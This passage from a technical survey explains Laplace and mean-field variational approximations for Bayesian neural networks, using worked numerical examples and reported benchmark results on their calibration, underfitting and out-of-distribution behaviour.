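The Kronecker-factored version approximates each layer's block of $G$ with the Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a single training example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and a signal passed back from the output, so the block factors exactly into one matrix for the input and one for the signal. With many examples, the exact block is a sum of such products. The approximation instead multiplies the sum of the input matrices by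 the sum of the signal matrices and divides by the number of examples. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) says this reduces the block for a layer with $D_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $D_{\text{out}}$ outputs from about $D_{\text{in}}^2 D_{\text{out}}^2$ numbers to $D_{\text{in}}^2 + D_{\text{out}}^2$. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that is a reduction from 69 billion numbers to about half a million.

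The approximation adds some curvature that isn't there. Suppose one example has an input of 1 and a signal of 0, and a second has an input of 0 and a signal of 1. Neither adds any curvature, but the approximation gives $1 \times 1 / 2 = 0.5$.

According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), the Laplace approximation had fallen out of favour because the curvature of larger networks took too much computation, and Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) were the first to revive it, using this factorisation in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*. Their version needs two square matrices per layer and no retraining, so people can apply it to networks already in use. It gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data than the diagonal version.

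The last-layer version treats every other weight as fixed. A network's output is linear in its last layer's weights, so the Gauss-Newton matrix and the linearised prediction are both exact for those weights. The subnetwork version uses a small set of weights chosen from anywhere in the network. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) argues that a full covariance over such a set can represent the whole network's predictive distribution well. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) draws samples without forming the covariance matrix, which made it possible to apply linearised Laplace to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

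*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compared most of these versions on small image datasets and found the diagonal version significantly worse than the Kronecker-factored one. More surprisingly, when the network had already been trained, treating only the last layer as uncertain usually worked better than treating all the weights as uncertain.

### Choosing the prior variance

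In principle, weight decay during training already fixes the prior variance. In practice people usually choose it again afterwards, because the forecasts depend on it so heavily. One way is to try several values and keep the one with the best likelihood on held-out data. The other uses the evidence, which the Gaussian supplies almost for free:

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) + \log p(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(G + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_p^2} I\Big),$$

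where $d$ is the number of weights. Maximising this over $\sigma_p^2$ needs no held-out data. In the one-weight model with a single label of 2 at $x = 1$, the evidence is 0.104 for a prior variance of 1, 0.121 for 3 and 0.039 for 100. The maximum is at 3. A narrower prior makes a label of 2 unlikely, and a wider one spreads its probability over labels that never occurred.

For a deep network, the formula has the same faults as the Gaussian approximation, which gave an evidence wrong by a large factor for the cross-shaped posterior in the previous section. Tuning the prior variance after training is also inconsistent, because a different variance would have produced a different MAP estimate. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, call the practice theoretically unjustified but crucial to performance. Daxberger and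 colleagues found that tuning the variance during training instead worked reliably only when the approximation covered all the weights, and they recommend it when good settings are unknown.

### A network that underfits after training

The difference between the two ways of predicting is easiest to see in the product network from the previous section, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, again with standard Gaussian priors and noise of variance 1. Suppose ten observations at $x = 1$ average 1.1. The MAP estimate is $(1, 1)$, where the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight, $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, cancels the gradient of the log-prior, $-1$.

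The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is 1 at this point, so each observation adds a matrix of ones to $G$. Adding the prior precision gives

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix} 11 & -10 \\ -10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The precision is 21 along the direction $(1, 1)$ but only 1, the prior's contribution, along $(1, -1)$. The ten observations add no precision along $(1, -1)$ because raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the product unchanged to first order.

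Moving along $(1, -1)$ keeps the product of the weights constant only to first order, and one standard deviation is a large enough step for the higher-order change to matter. It leads to the weights $(1.71, 0.29)$, whose product is 0.5. A step the other way also gives 0.5, so the errors don't cancel. The average product over all draws is 1 plus the covariance of the two weights, or $1 - 10/21 \approx 0.52$. The linearised network at $x = 1$ is $1 + (w_1 - 1) + (w_2 - 1)$. It doesn't change along $(1, -1)$, so its mean stays at 1 and its variance is $2/21$.

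| Forecast for $f(1)$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Laplace, draws put through the network | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Linearised Laplace | 1.00 | 0.10 |

More data at $x = 1$ would not improve the second row, because the precision along $(1, -1)$ would stay at 1 and the average over draws would stay about 0.5 below the value that the data support. The dropped curvature term explains some of this gap. The off-diagonal entries of the full second-derivative matrix are 9 instead of 10, which doubles the precision along $(1, -1)$ and raises the average to 0.78, still well short of 0.95.

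### Why linearising repairs it

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) argue in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that the underfitting comes from computing the covariance for one model and predicting with another. The Gauss-Newton matrix drops the part of the curvature that would be zero if the network were linear in its weights, so $\Sigma$ is the covariance for the linearised network. Running weights sampled with this covariance through the original network is therefore inconsistent, and predicting with the linearised network fixes this.

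The test used a convolutional network, with the same Kronecker-factored Gaussian for both kinds of prediction. Each method had its own prior variance, chosen on validation data. The results below are for CIFAR-10, and the last column is the AUROC for telling its test images from photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Out-of-distribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 80.9 | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
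| Laplace, draws put through the network | 21.7 | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| The same with damping | 80.8 | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised Laplace | 81.4 | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Linearised Laplace as a Gaussian process | 81.0 | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

Linearising raised accuracy from 21.7% to 81.4% without changing the Gaussian. The gain over the plain MAP estimate is much smaller, and ECE got worse. The last row suggests that the Kronecker factors are part of the cause. The method in that row uses the fact that a linear model with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process with covariance $\sigma_p^2 J(x) J(x')^\top$, so it can work with a matrix over training examples instead of weights. This keeps all the correlations, and it gave by far the best ECE even though Immer and colleagues could run it on only 3,200 of the training images.

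The damped row shows the variant that Ritter and colleagues used, which explains why their results looked good. Damping adds extra terms to the Kronecker factors, which can make the Gaussian narrower. Raising the prior precision from 1 to 10 after training has a similar effect in the product network, where the average over draws rises from 0.52 to 0.97. The linearised variance also drops by 30%, so the improvement comes from shrinking the uncertainty that the method was supposed to measure.

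Consistency alone doesn't explain why the linear model is the better of the two. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) give a geometric reason in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. The direction $(1, -1)$ is tangent at $(1, 1)$ to the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, along which the function stays the same. The Gaussian spreads along the straight tangent and leaves the curve, while the true posterior bends with it. In the linearised network, the function stays the same along the tangent instead, so the Gaussian's spread in that direction doesn't change the predictions.

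A large network has millions of such tangent directions, and the Gaussian is as wide as the prior in each of them. Roy and colleagues tested this explanation of underfitting by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which leaves fewer directions uninformed by the data. Underfitting became milder, as they had predicted. The explanation also fits the finding that last-layer Laplace approximations do better, since they have few uninformed directions and the network really is linear in those weights.

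If a weight direction that the training data don't inform affects the output on unfamiliar inputs, linearised Laplace keeps that effect through the Jacobian $J(x^*)$, so its predictive variance can still grow on those inputs.

### Confidence far from the data

The growth of that variance matters most for ReLU classifiers. When an input is multiplied by an ever larger number $\delta$, the network eventually behaves like a linear function of $\delta$. Its output then grows without limit and its predicted probability goes to 1, even if the input is unlike anything in the training set. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, a Gaussian over the weights keeps the probability from going to 1, even if it covers only the last layer.

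This happens because the standard deviation of the output also grows in proportion to $\delta$. Suppose that the output is $\delta$ and its variance is $\delta^2$. At $\delta = 10$, the network alone gives a probability of 0.99995. Dividing the output by $\sqrt{1 + \pi\delta^2/8}$ reduces this to 0.83, and the probability never exceeds about 0.83 at any distance. The limit depends on the covariance, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will be near 0.5. The division does not change the sign of the output, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

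In experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, a classifier for two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on random noise images multiplied by 100. The last-layer Laplace approximation cut this to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. Average confidence on real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The noise test was fairly similar to the tuning criterion, because they had chosen the prior variance partly to get low confidence on unscaled noise.

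The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace lowered confidence on distant noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. For one trained on MNIST, it had almost no effect, leaving confidence at 99.9%, while a Kronecker-factored version over all layers lowered it to 55.6%. The gain was small for more ordinary out-of-distribution images, with the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers rising from 95.8% to 96.4%.

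Speed was the stronger reason to approximate only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, fitting took 23 seconds and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network. The all-layer Kronecker version took 78 seconds to fit and 151 to predict with 20 draws.

Daxberger and colleagues then argued for everyday use of the method. They released a software library whose default is a Kronecker-factored last layer, with the prior variance tuned after training to maximize the evidence. They compared it with more computationally demanding methods on out-of-distribution images, where lower confidence and higher AUROC are better. The figures are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

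| Method | Average confidence (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 58.8 | 88.7 |
| Small-batch HMC | 69.4 | 90.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4 | 94.0 |

Laplace made the network less confident but no better at ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones. However, it added almost no time, while the other three methods took two to five times as long as ordinary training and prediction. Of those three, only the ensemble clearly beat Laplace on AUROC.

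The same Gaussians help when a network is trained on one task after another, where an ordinary network tends to forget the earlier ones. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), Ritter and colleagues used the Gaussian from each task as the prior for the next, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Daxberger and colleagues also used the evidence to tune the prior, and reached about 96% accuracy after ten tasks, each a version of MNIST with its pixels in a different order.

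These networks were small by current standards. Newer software includes *laplax* (2025), a package for JAX. Researchers have also used the Laplace approximation with function-space priors, as in FSP-Laplace, and on the small adapters that people train when they fine-tune language models.

### Gaussians that follow the curve

Linearising changes the model to suit the Gaussian. The alternative is to keep the network and bend the Gaussian. Bergamin and colleagues do this by measuring distance on the surface of the training loss, as a hiker would, instead of on a flat map of the weights. With $L$ for the loss including the prior's penalty, the rule for distances is the matrix

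$$M(w) = I + \nabla L(w)\,\nabla L(w)^\top,$$

which makes steps up a steep slope longer than steps along a valley floor. They draw a step from the ordinary Laplace approximation, treat it as a starting velocity, and follow the straightest possible path on the surface for one unit of time.

In the product network, the draw that ended at $(1.71, 0.29)$ now curves away from the slope and ends near $(1.63, 0.58)$, where the output is 0.94 instead of 0.5. Bergamin and colleagues report consistent improvements over the ordinary approximation and less sensitivity to the choice of prior. But every draw requires solving a differential equation, and each step of the solver requires gradients of the loss over the training set or a batch of it.

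Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, apply the same method to models that generate images and other data. These models may reproduce their training examples almost exactly. Perturbing the weights reduces this copying, but they found that ordinary Laplace draws also worsen the fit, while draws that follow the loss surface largely preserve it.

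Roy and colleagues use a random walk in weight space with many small steps, recalculating the Gauss-Newton matrix after each one so that the walk can follow a curve such as $w_1 w_2 = 1$. Linearised Laplace corresponds to a single large step. They prove that the walk's distribution does not underfit even when the sampled weights are used in the original network, and in their experiments it fitted better than linearised Laplace.

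Søren Hauberg, a co-author of the paper, said in a lecture at a DTU PhD school in August 2026 that the random walk was "too expensive to be worth it" and that his group did not currently recommend its own methods. He also presented a related method that needs less computation because it draws weights only along the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. On an image classifier with 28 million weights, this method improved out-of-distribution detection without affecting in-distribution performance.

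### Skipping the weights altogether

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, approximate the predictive distribution for regression directly. They add the network's own prediction $\hat{y}$ for a new input to the training set as if it were a real label, then refit. The approximate log density of $\hat{y}$ is the resulting change in the log likelihood at the best weights, plus the change in the log prior there, minus half the change in the log determinant of the curvature matrix.

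The one-weight model shows how this measures uncertainty. Suppose that 100 observations at $x = 1$ average 2 and the prior is flat. At a new input of 10, the model predicts 20. Adding that point doesn't move the weight, but it raises the curvature from 100 to 200, because a point at $x = 10$ carries as much information about the weight as 100 points at $x = 1$. The density at the prediction is therefore a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ lower than noise alone would give, which matches the exact predictive variance of 2, twice the noise variance. At a new input of 1, the curvature only rises from 100 to 101, so the density hardly changes. The method therefore treats a prediction as uncertain when adding it to the data would raise the curvature by a large factor.

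Refitting a network for every prediction would be far too slow, so a second version approximates the refit. On simulated and real regression data, both versions were better calibrated than classical Laplace approximations, and neither needs sampling. The derivation expands the log likelihood around one peak with positive curvature. In a network with many flat directions, its determinants would be close to zero without an added term such as the prior precision. The method doesn't yet cover classification.

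### What linearisation gives up

Linearised Laplace remains the most practical of the versions that treat every weight as uncertain. Its main drawback is that it loses the gains from averaging over different functions, which can improve a forecast, as it did for HMC on CIFAR-10. In regression, its mean forecast is always the output of the MAP network, so it can give that forecast better error bars but can't improve the forecast itself. In classification, the averaging may shift the probabilities a little.

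It also fixes the features at their trained values. The covariance $\sigma_p^2 J(x)J(x')^\top$ depends on what the network learned, which is an advantage over the infinitely wide networks discussed earlier, but the approximation ignores uncertainty about which features the network should have learned. The linearised predictive distribution also cannot represent solutions far from the MAP estimate, and in regression it cannot have more than one peak.

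A more dangerous loss occurs where the slopes are zero. If the ten observations of the product network average 0 instead of 1.1, the MAP estimate is the origin, where the ordinary Laplace approximation was no narrower than the prior. Linearised Laplace makes the opposite error and underestimates the uncertainty. Both derivatives of $w_1 w_2 x$ are zero at the origin, so it gives the output a standard deviation of 0 at every input, although the exact value at $x = 1$ is 0.23. It likewise ignores anything a spare tanh unit might contribute on new inputs if the unit's weights have all decayed to zero.

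A linearised prediction also takes more computation than an ordinary one, which needs only one pass through the network. It requires the derivative of every output with respect to every uncertain weight, which for a ResNet-18 with ten classes is 110 million numbers per image. The last-layer version avoids this because the derivatives it needs are just the inputs to the last layer, but it assumes that the other 11 million weights are known exactly.

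## What goes wrong when the Gaussian treats weights as independent?

The Laplace approximation builds its Gaussian from the curvature at a single peak of the posterior. Variational inference fits the Gaussian closest to the posterior overall, so it can account for how the network behaves away from the peak. For large networks, practitioners usually restrict the fit to mean-field Gaussians, which have no correlations between weights. The resulting predictions tend to be too uncertain on inputs that resemble the training data and too confident elsewhere, and in very wide networks the approximation may learn almost nothing.

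### The variational objective

Let $q$ be the Gaussian. Variational inference minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ over weights drawn from $q$. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big).$$

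The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the first part lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. A divergence is never negative, so the first part is at most the log evidence and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The ELBO's first term measures how well weights drawn from $q$ fit the data on average, and its second term penalizes moving $q$ away from the prior. If the prior on a weight has mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty for a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s$ is $\frac{1}{2}(m^2 + s - 1 - \log s)$, which grows without limit as $s$ goes to zero.

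In the one-weight model with a single label of 2 at $x = 1$, the ELBO is highest at $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, where the Gaussian equals the exact posterior. Its value there is −2.27, the logarithm of the evidence (0.104) given earlier.

When no allowed Gaussian matches the posterior, the best one is usually too narrow. The divergence is an average over $q$, so it is large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but it hardly changes if $q$ misses a region where the posterior has plenty. If the posterior is itself a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the best mean-field Gaussian has the same mean and the variances

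$$s_i = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

This is the variance that weight $i$ would have if all the other weights were known exactly. The true variance, $\Sigma_{ii}$, includes the uncertainty about the other weights and is never smaller.

### Too uncertain on familiar inputs

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that in Bayesian linear regression, mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty about the weights but not about all the predictions. The formula above is why people often say, more generally, that mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty.

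Take a linear model with two weights, prior and noise variances of 1, and ten training inputs at $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Adding the precisions gives

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ 5 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -5 \\ -5 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each weight has a true variance of 6/11, or 0.55, but a mean-field variance of 1/6, or 0.167. The mean-field Gaussian gives the output the same variance for every input of length 1, whereas the exact posterior gives different variances along the direction of the data and at right angles to it. The problem is much worse with 1,024 weights and ten identical inputs of length 1, each spread evenly over the weights. The table shows the variance of the output, without label noise, for new inputs of length 1.

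| Number of weights | New input | Exact posterior | Mean-field Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| 2 | At right angles to the data | 1 | 0.167 |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.091 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | At right angles to the data | 1 | 0.99 |

The variance was 1 in every row before training, so with 1,024 weights, training barely reduces the mean-field Gaussian's uncertainty at the training inputs. The ten examples determine one combination of the weights precisely, but they add a precision of only 10/1,024 to each weight taken separately, and a mean-field Gaussian can store only these separate precisions. The mean of the forecast is still exactly right.

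For linear regression with an isotropic Gaussian prior, Odgers and colleagues proved that the mean-field variance is never below the exact variance in the direction in which the training inputs vary most. They also proved that the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the posterior's principal directions average exactly 1, so underestimates in some directions must come with overestimates in others. With two weights, for example, the ratios can be 11/6 and 1/6.

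Their main theorem concerns new inputs distributed like the training inputs. With a prior variance of 1, $n$ examples and $d$ weights, the average output variance over the training inputs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(d - \text{total variance of the weights}\big)$$

for the exact posterior and for the best mean-field Gaussian alike. With two weights, this gives $(2 - 12/11)/10 = 0.091$ and $(2 - 1/3)/10 = 0.167$. The mean-field Gaussian has the smaller total variance, so its average output variance on the training inputs is larger. If new inputs are instead equally likely to point in any direction, it underestimates the variance on average.

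They also proved that when all the training inputs lie along one evenly spread direction, the mean-field variance returns to the prior's as the number of weights grows. The proof assumes that the exact posterior variance along that direction stays fixed, which is appropriate for inputs of constant length. If every coordinate of the ten inputs were 1 regardless of the number of weights, each weight's mean-field variance would be 1/11 instead of the prior's 1. The forecast would still be poor, because with 1,024 weights the output variance at a training input would be 93, against 0.1 for the exact posterior.

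In their simulations of such data with 1,024 weights, the mean-field Gaussian had a far worse NLL on familiar inputs than the MAP estimate. They then fitted the curve $\text{sinc}(x)$ with a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. With 16 functions, the mean-field error bars matched the exact ones. With 1,024 functions, the exact error bars hardly changed, but the mean-field ones became much too wide.

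On real regression data sets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection, they used 500 such functions and looked for the common factor by which to multiply the mean-field variances so that the forecasts came closest to the exact ones. The best factor was below 1 for the training inputs and for test inputs like them. For out-of-distribution inputs, which they created by sorting the data on one variable and holding out part of the range, it was higher and often above 1. (In this model the factor is the temperature of a cold posterior.)

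Their evidence for neural networks is more limited. They used mean-field inference to train two networks on a sine curve, one with two layers of 16 units and one with two layers of 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger one had much wider error bars around the training points. The linear theory predicts this, but they had no exact posterior for comparison and call the result preliminary.

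The mean of the forecast stays correct only while the noise and prior variances are fixed. People often tune these variances by maximising the ELBO too, and Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, showed that in linear regression this leads to underfitting. The noise variance that maximises the ELBO is the average squared error plus the average output variance on the training inputs. In the example with 1,024 weights, if the squared errors average 1, the estimate rises to 1.99 under the mean-field Gaussian and to 1.09 under the exact posterior. The estimated signal strength also falls. The model then treats much of the signal as noise, so its next fit stays closer to the prior mean.

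### Too confident between clusters of data

A forecast should be less certain in the gap between two clusters of training data, but treating weights as independent can make the network too confident there. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights cannot show this extra uncertainty in many cases. If the straight line between two inputs passes through the origin, then at any point on it that is closer to the origin than both inputs, the output variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same holds if the line crosses, at right angles, the plane where one input variable is zero. Data are usually centred on zero, so the gap often lies in the region that the theorem covers.

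Suppose the data points are at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and a network has three hidden units computing $\max(0, x+1)$, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$. If their outgoing weights are $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, the output is a triangular bump with height $z$ at $x = 0$ that falls to zero at both data points. When $z$ has variance 1, the output has variance 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 at the data points. This requires the three weights to vary together. If they are independent, their contributions to the variance can only add. Only the first unit is active at $x = 0$, and its output is twice as large at $x = 1$, so it contributes four times as much variance there. Making the output variance small at $x = 1$ therefore also makes it small at $x = 0$.

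The limitation comes from the family of Gaussians, so a better optimiser or a different prior won't remove it. Foong and colleagues checked that the exact posterior doesn't share it. For two clusters of inputs in the plane, they sampled a network of 50 hidden units with HMC and computed the matching infinitely wide network. The two agreed almost perfectly. Both were much less certain between the clusters than at the data, whereas the mean-field Gaussian was equally confident in both places.

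They then used active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next, to test whether the error matters in practice. The data set, Naval, has 11,934 measurements from ship propulsion plants, each with 14 input variables. Each model started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the input it was least certain about. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

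| Hidden layers | Infinitely wide network, chosen examples | Infinitely wide network, random examples | Mean-field, chosen examples | Mean-field, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty cut the exact method's error to a third, but it did worse than choosing at random for mean-field networks with one to three hidden layers. The network with one hidden layer never chose an example from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, as expected from the theorem.

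Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal this problem, and according to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), the usual random splits of the UCI data sets do not test for it. The paper also found that linearised Laplace, which keeps the correlations between weights, did far better than mean-field inference in the gaps between regions of training data.

### Can depth replace correlations?

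The error in the table shrinks with depth. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues that independent weights are not a serious restriction in deep networks. Forecasts depend on the distribution over functions, and a deep network can turn a simple distribution over weights into a complicated one over functions.

For example, the two-weight linear model can be given a first layer with fixed weights that computes $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Independent outgoing weights with variances 1/11 and 1 then give the exact forecast variance for every input, even though the two weights in the original posterior had a correlation of −5/6.

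Farquhar and colleagues proved that in networks without nonlinearities, at least three layers of independent weights can produce correlations between every pair of entries in the product of the weight matrices. Three layers can also reproduce any Gaussian with Kronecker-factored covariance, the structure described for the Laplace approximation, but not every possible covariance. For nonlinear networks with piecewise-linear units that are never completely off, such as leaky ReLU, they proved that such correlations can arise within a small region around an input. They believe this also holds for ordinary ReLU networks in practice.

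Both groups also proved that an independent Gaussian over the weights can produce very flexible output distributions if the network has at least two hidden layers and is wide enough. Foong and colleagues showed that, in a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the output can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance over a bounded set of inputs. The second hidden layer in their construction has two units. One computes the desired mean, and the other computes the desired standard deviation, which is multiplied by an outgoing weight with mean 0 and variance 1. Farquhar and colleagues extended the result to the full distribution of the output at each input.

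These theorems show that a good mean-field Gaussian exists, but not that variational inference will find it. The constructions need weights that hardly vary, which the ELBO penalises heavily. In the two-weight example, giving each of the four weights in the extra layer a standard deviation of 0.01 adds a penalty of about 4.4 per weight, or 17 in total, under a standard Gaussian prior. Ignoring the correlation in the original model lowers the ELBO by only 0.59, so maximising the ELBO is unlikely to produce the better forecast. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

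The experiments of Foong and colleagues support this. In networks of several depths, the mean-field standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the gap between clusters of data and somewhat too large at the clusters. Deeper networks did no better. When they started the optimisation from weights whose predictions had the right shape, it still moved to a solution without uncertainty in the gap, which suggests that the objective is at least part of the cause.

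Farquhar and colleagues, however, have evidence that ignoring correlations matters less in deeper networks. They sampled small networks of about 1,000 weights with HMC and fitted two Gaussians to one peak of the posterior, one with all correlations and one with none. The additional error from ignoring correlations was large in shallow networks and fell quickly as depth increased. On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, mean-field inference matched full-covariance inference once the network had two hidden layers. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained with mean-field inference, did show considerable uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC.

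Farquhar and colleagues also compared published results on ImageNet. A ResNet-152 reached 80.0% accuracy with a diagonal Gaussian and 79.1% with a low-rank one, both fitted with SWAG, a method that builds a Gaussian from weights recorded late in training. The diagonal version's expected calibration error was 0.057, about twice the low-rank version's 0.028. They call this difference marginal, which seems to understate it. The ImageNet test images also resemble the training images, so these results don't test how either Gaussian behaves in gaps in the data.

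The two groups measured different things. Assuming independence does little harm around one peak of a deep network's posterior, or to accuracy on familiar images. But error bars in unfamiliar regions can still be wrong, at any network depth either group tested.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

Width causes a separate problem, which affects the mean of the forecast as well as its variance. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that the forecasts of the best mean-field Gaussian converge to those of the prior as the width of a fully connected network goes to infinity. The theorem covers networks of any depth with Gaussian noise, a fixed data set and an odd activation function such as tanh.

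The linear network from the section on exact posteriors shows why, with its output now scaled by $1/\sqrt{M}$:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m},$$

with a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. Suppose that ten observations at $x = 1$ all equal 1 and the noise variance is 1. The exact posterior of a very wide network gives a slope of about 10/11. As before, the slope comes from slight correlations between incoming and outgoing weights, whose means are all zero. In a mean-field Gaussian the correlations are zero, so the average slope can come only from the means, and for an average slope of 1 the products of the means must add up to $\sqrt{M}$.

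The penalty in the ELBO is at least half the sum of the squared means, which is at least the sum of the products of paired means. An average slope of 1 therefore requires a penalty of at least $\sqrt{M}$. Under the prior, the expected log likelihood is 10 below its highest possible value, so any Gaussian with a penalty above 10 has a lower ELBO than the prior itself. With $M = 10{,}000$ hidden units, the average slope under the best mean-field Gaussian is at most 0.1.

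Coker and colleagues confirmed the effect on small data sets with tanh networks, where the fit worsened as the networks got wider. With two observations of −1 and 1, the mean prediction of a network with more than 1,000 hidden units was within about 0.01 of zero everywhere.

The result does not always hold for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even when its incoming weights have mean zero, so small means on the outgoing weights can change the forecast. Means of $1/\sqrt{M}$ on all $M$ outgoing weights add only 1/2 to the penalty, whatever the width. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a data set on which a wide ReLU network's forecast remains different from the prior forecast. On the other data sets they tried, wider ReLU networks still fitted worse.

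Networks of normal size are far from the limit. The theorem's guarantee requires a width much larger than $n^{L+1}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ the number of hidden layers, so 1,000 examples and two hidden layers would require far more than a billion units per layer. Coker and colleagues call their bounds too loose for the widths people use. The theorem offers an explanation for the underfitting that others have observed in mean-field networks, but it can't predict how much a particular network will underfit.

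### Making mean-field training work at scale

For years, training was also unreliable for large networks, because early methods fitted the means and variances by ordinary gradient descent and the gradients were noisy. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser called IVON, which maximises the ELBO with about as much computation as Adam, the usual optimiser for deep learning.

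At each step, IVON draws weights $w$ from the current Gaussian, with means $m$ and variances $\sigma^2$, and computes the gradient of the loss there. Multiplying this gradient by $(w - m)/\sigma^2$ gives a rough estimate of the curvature for each weight, because the gradient changes more with distance from $m$ where the loss is more curved. IVON averages these estimates over many steps to get $h$ and sets

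$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. The steps in $m$ are the averaged gradient, including weight decay, divided by $h + \delta$. In the two-weight linear model, $h$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 10, which gives the mean-field variance of 1/6.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights from scratch. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with a version of Adam. They also compared IVON with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20.

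| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9 | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Older mean-field method (Bayes by Backprop) | 91.1 | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Linearised last-layer Laplace | 91.5 | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 93.6 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Mixture of 5 IVON runs | 94.4 | 0.179 | 0.029 |

The gain in calibration came mostly from averaging over draws. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the network at the mean weights had an ECE of 0.152, and averaging over 64 draws cut this to 0.021 while accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point. An earlier version of the mixture won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a posterior sampled on hundreds of TPUs.

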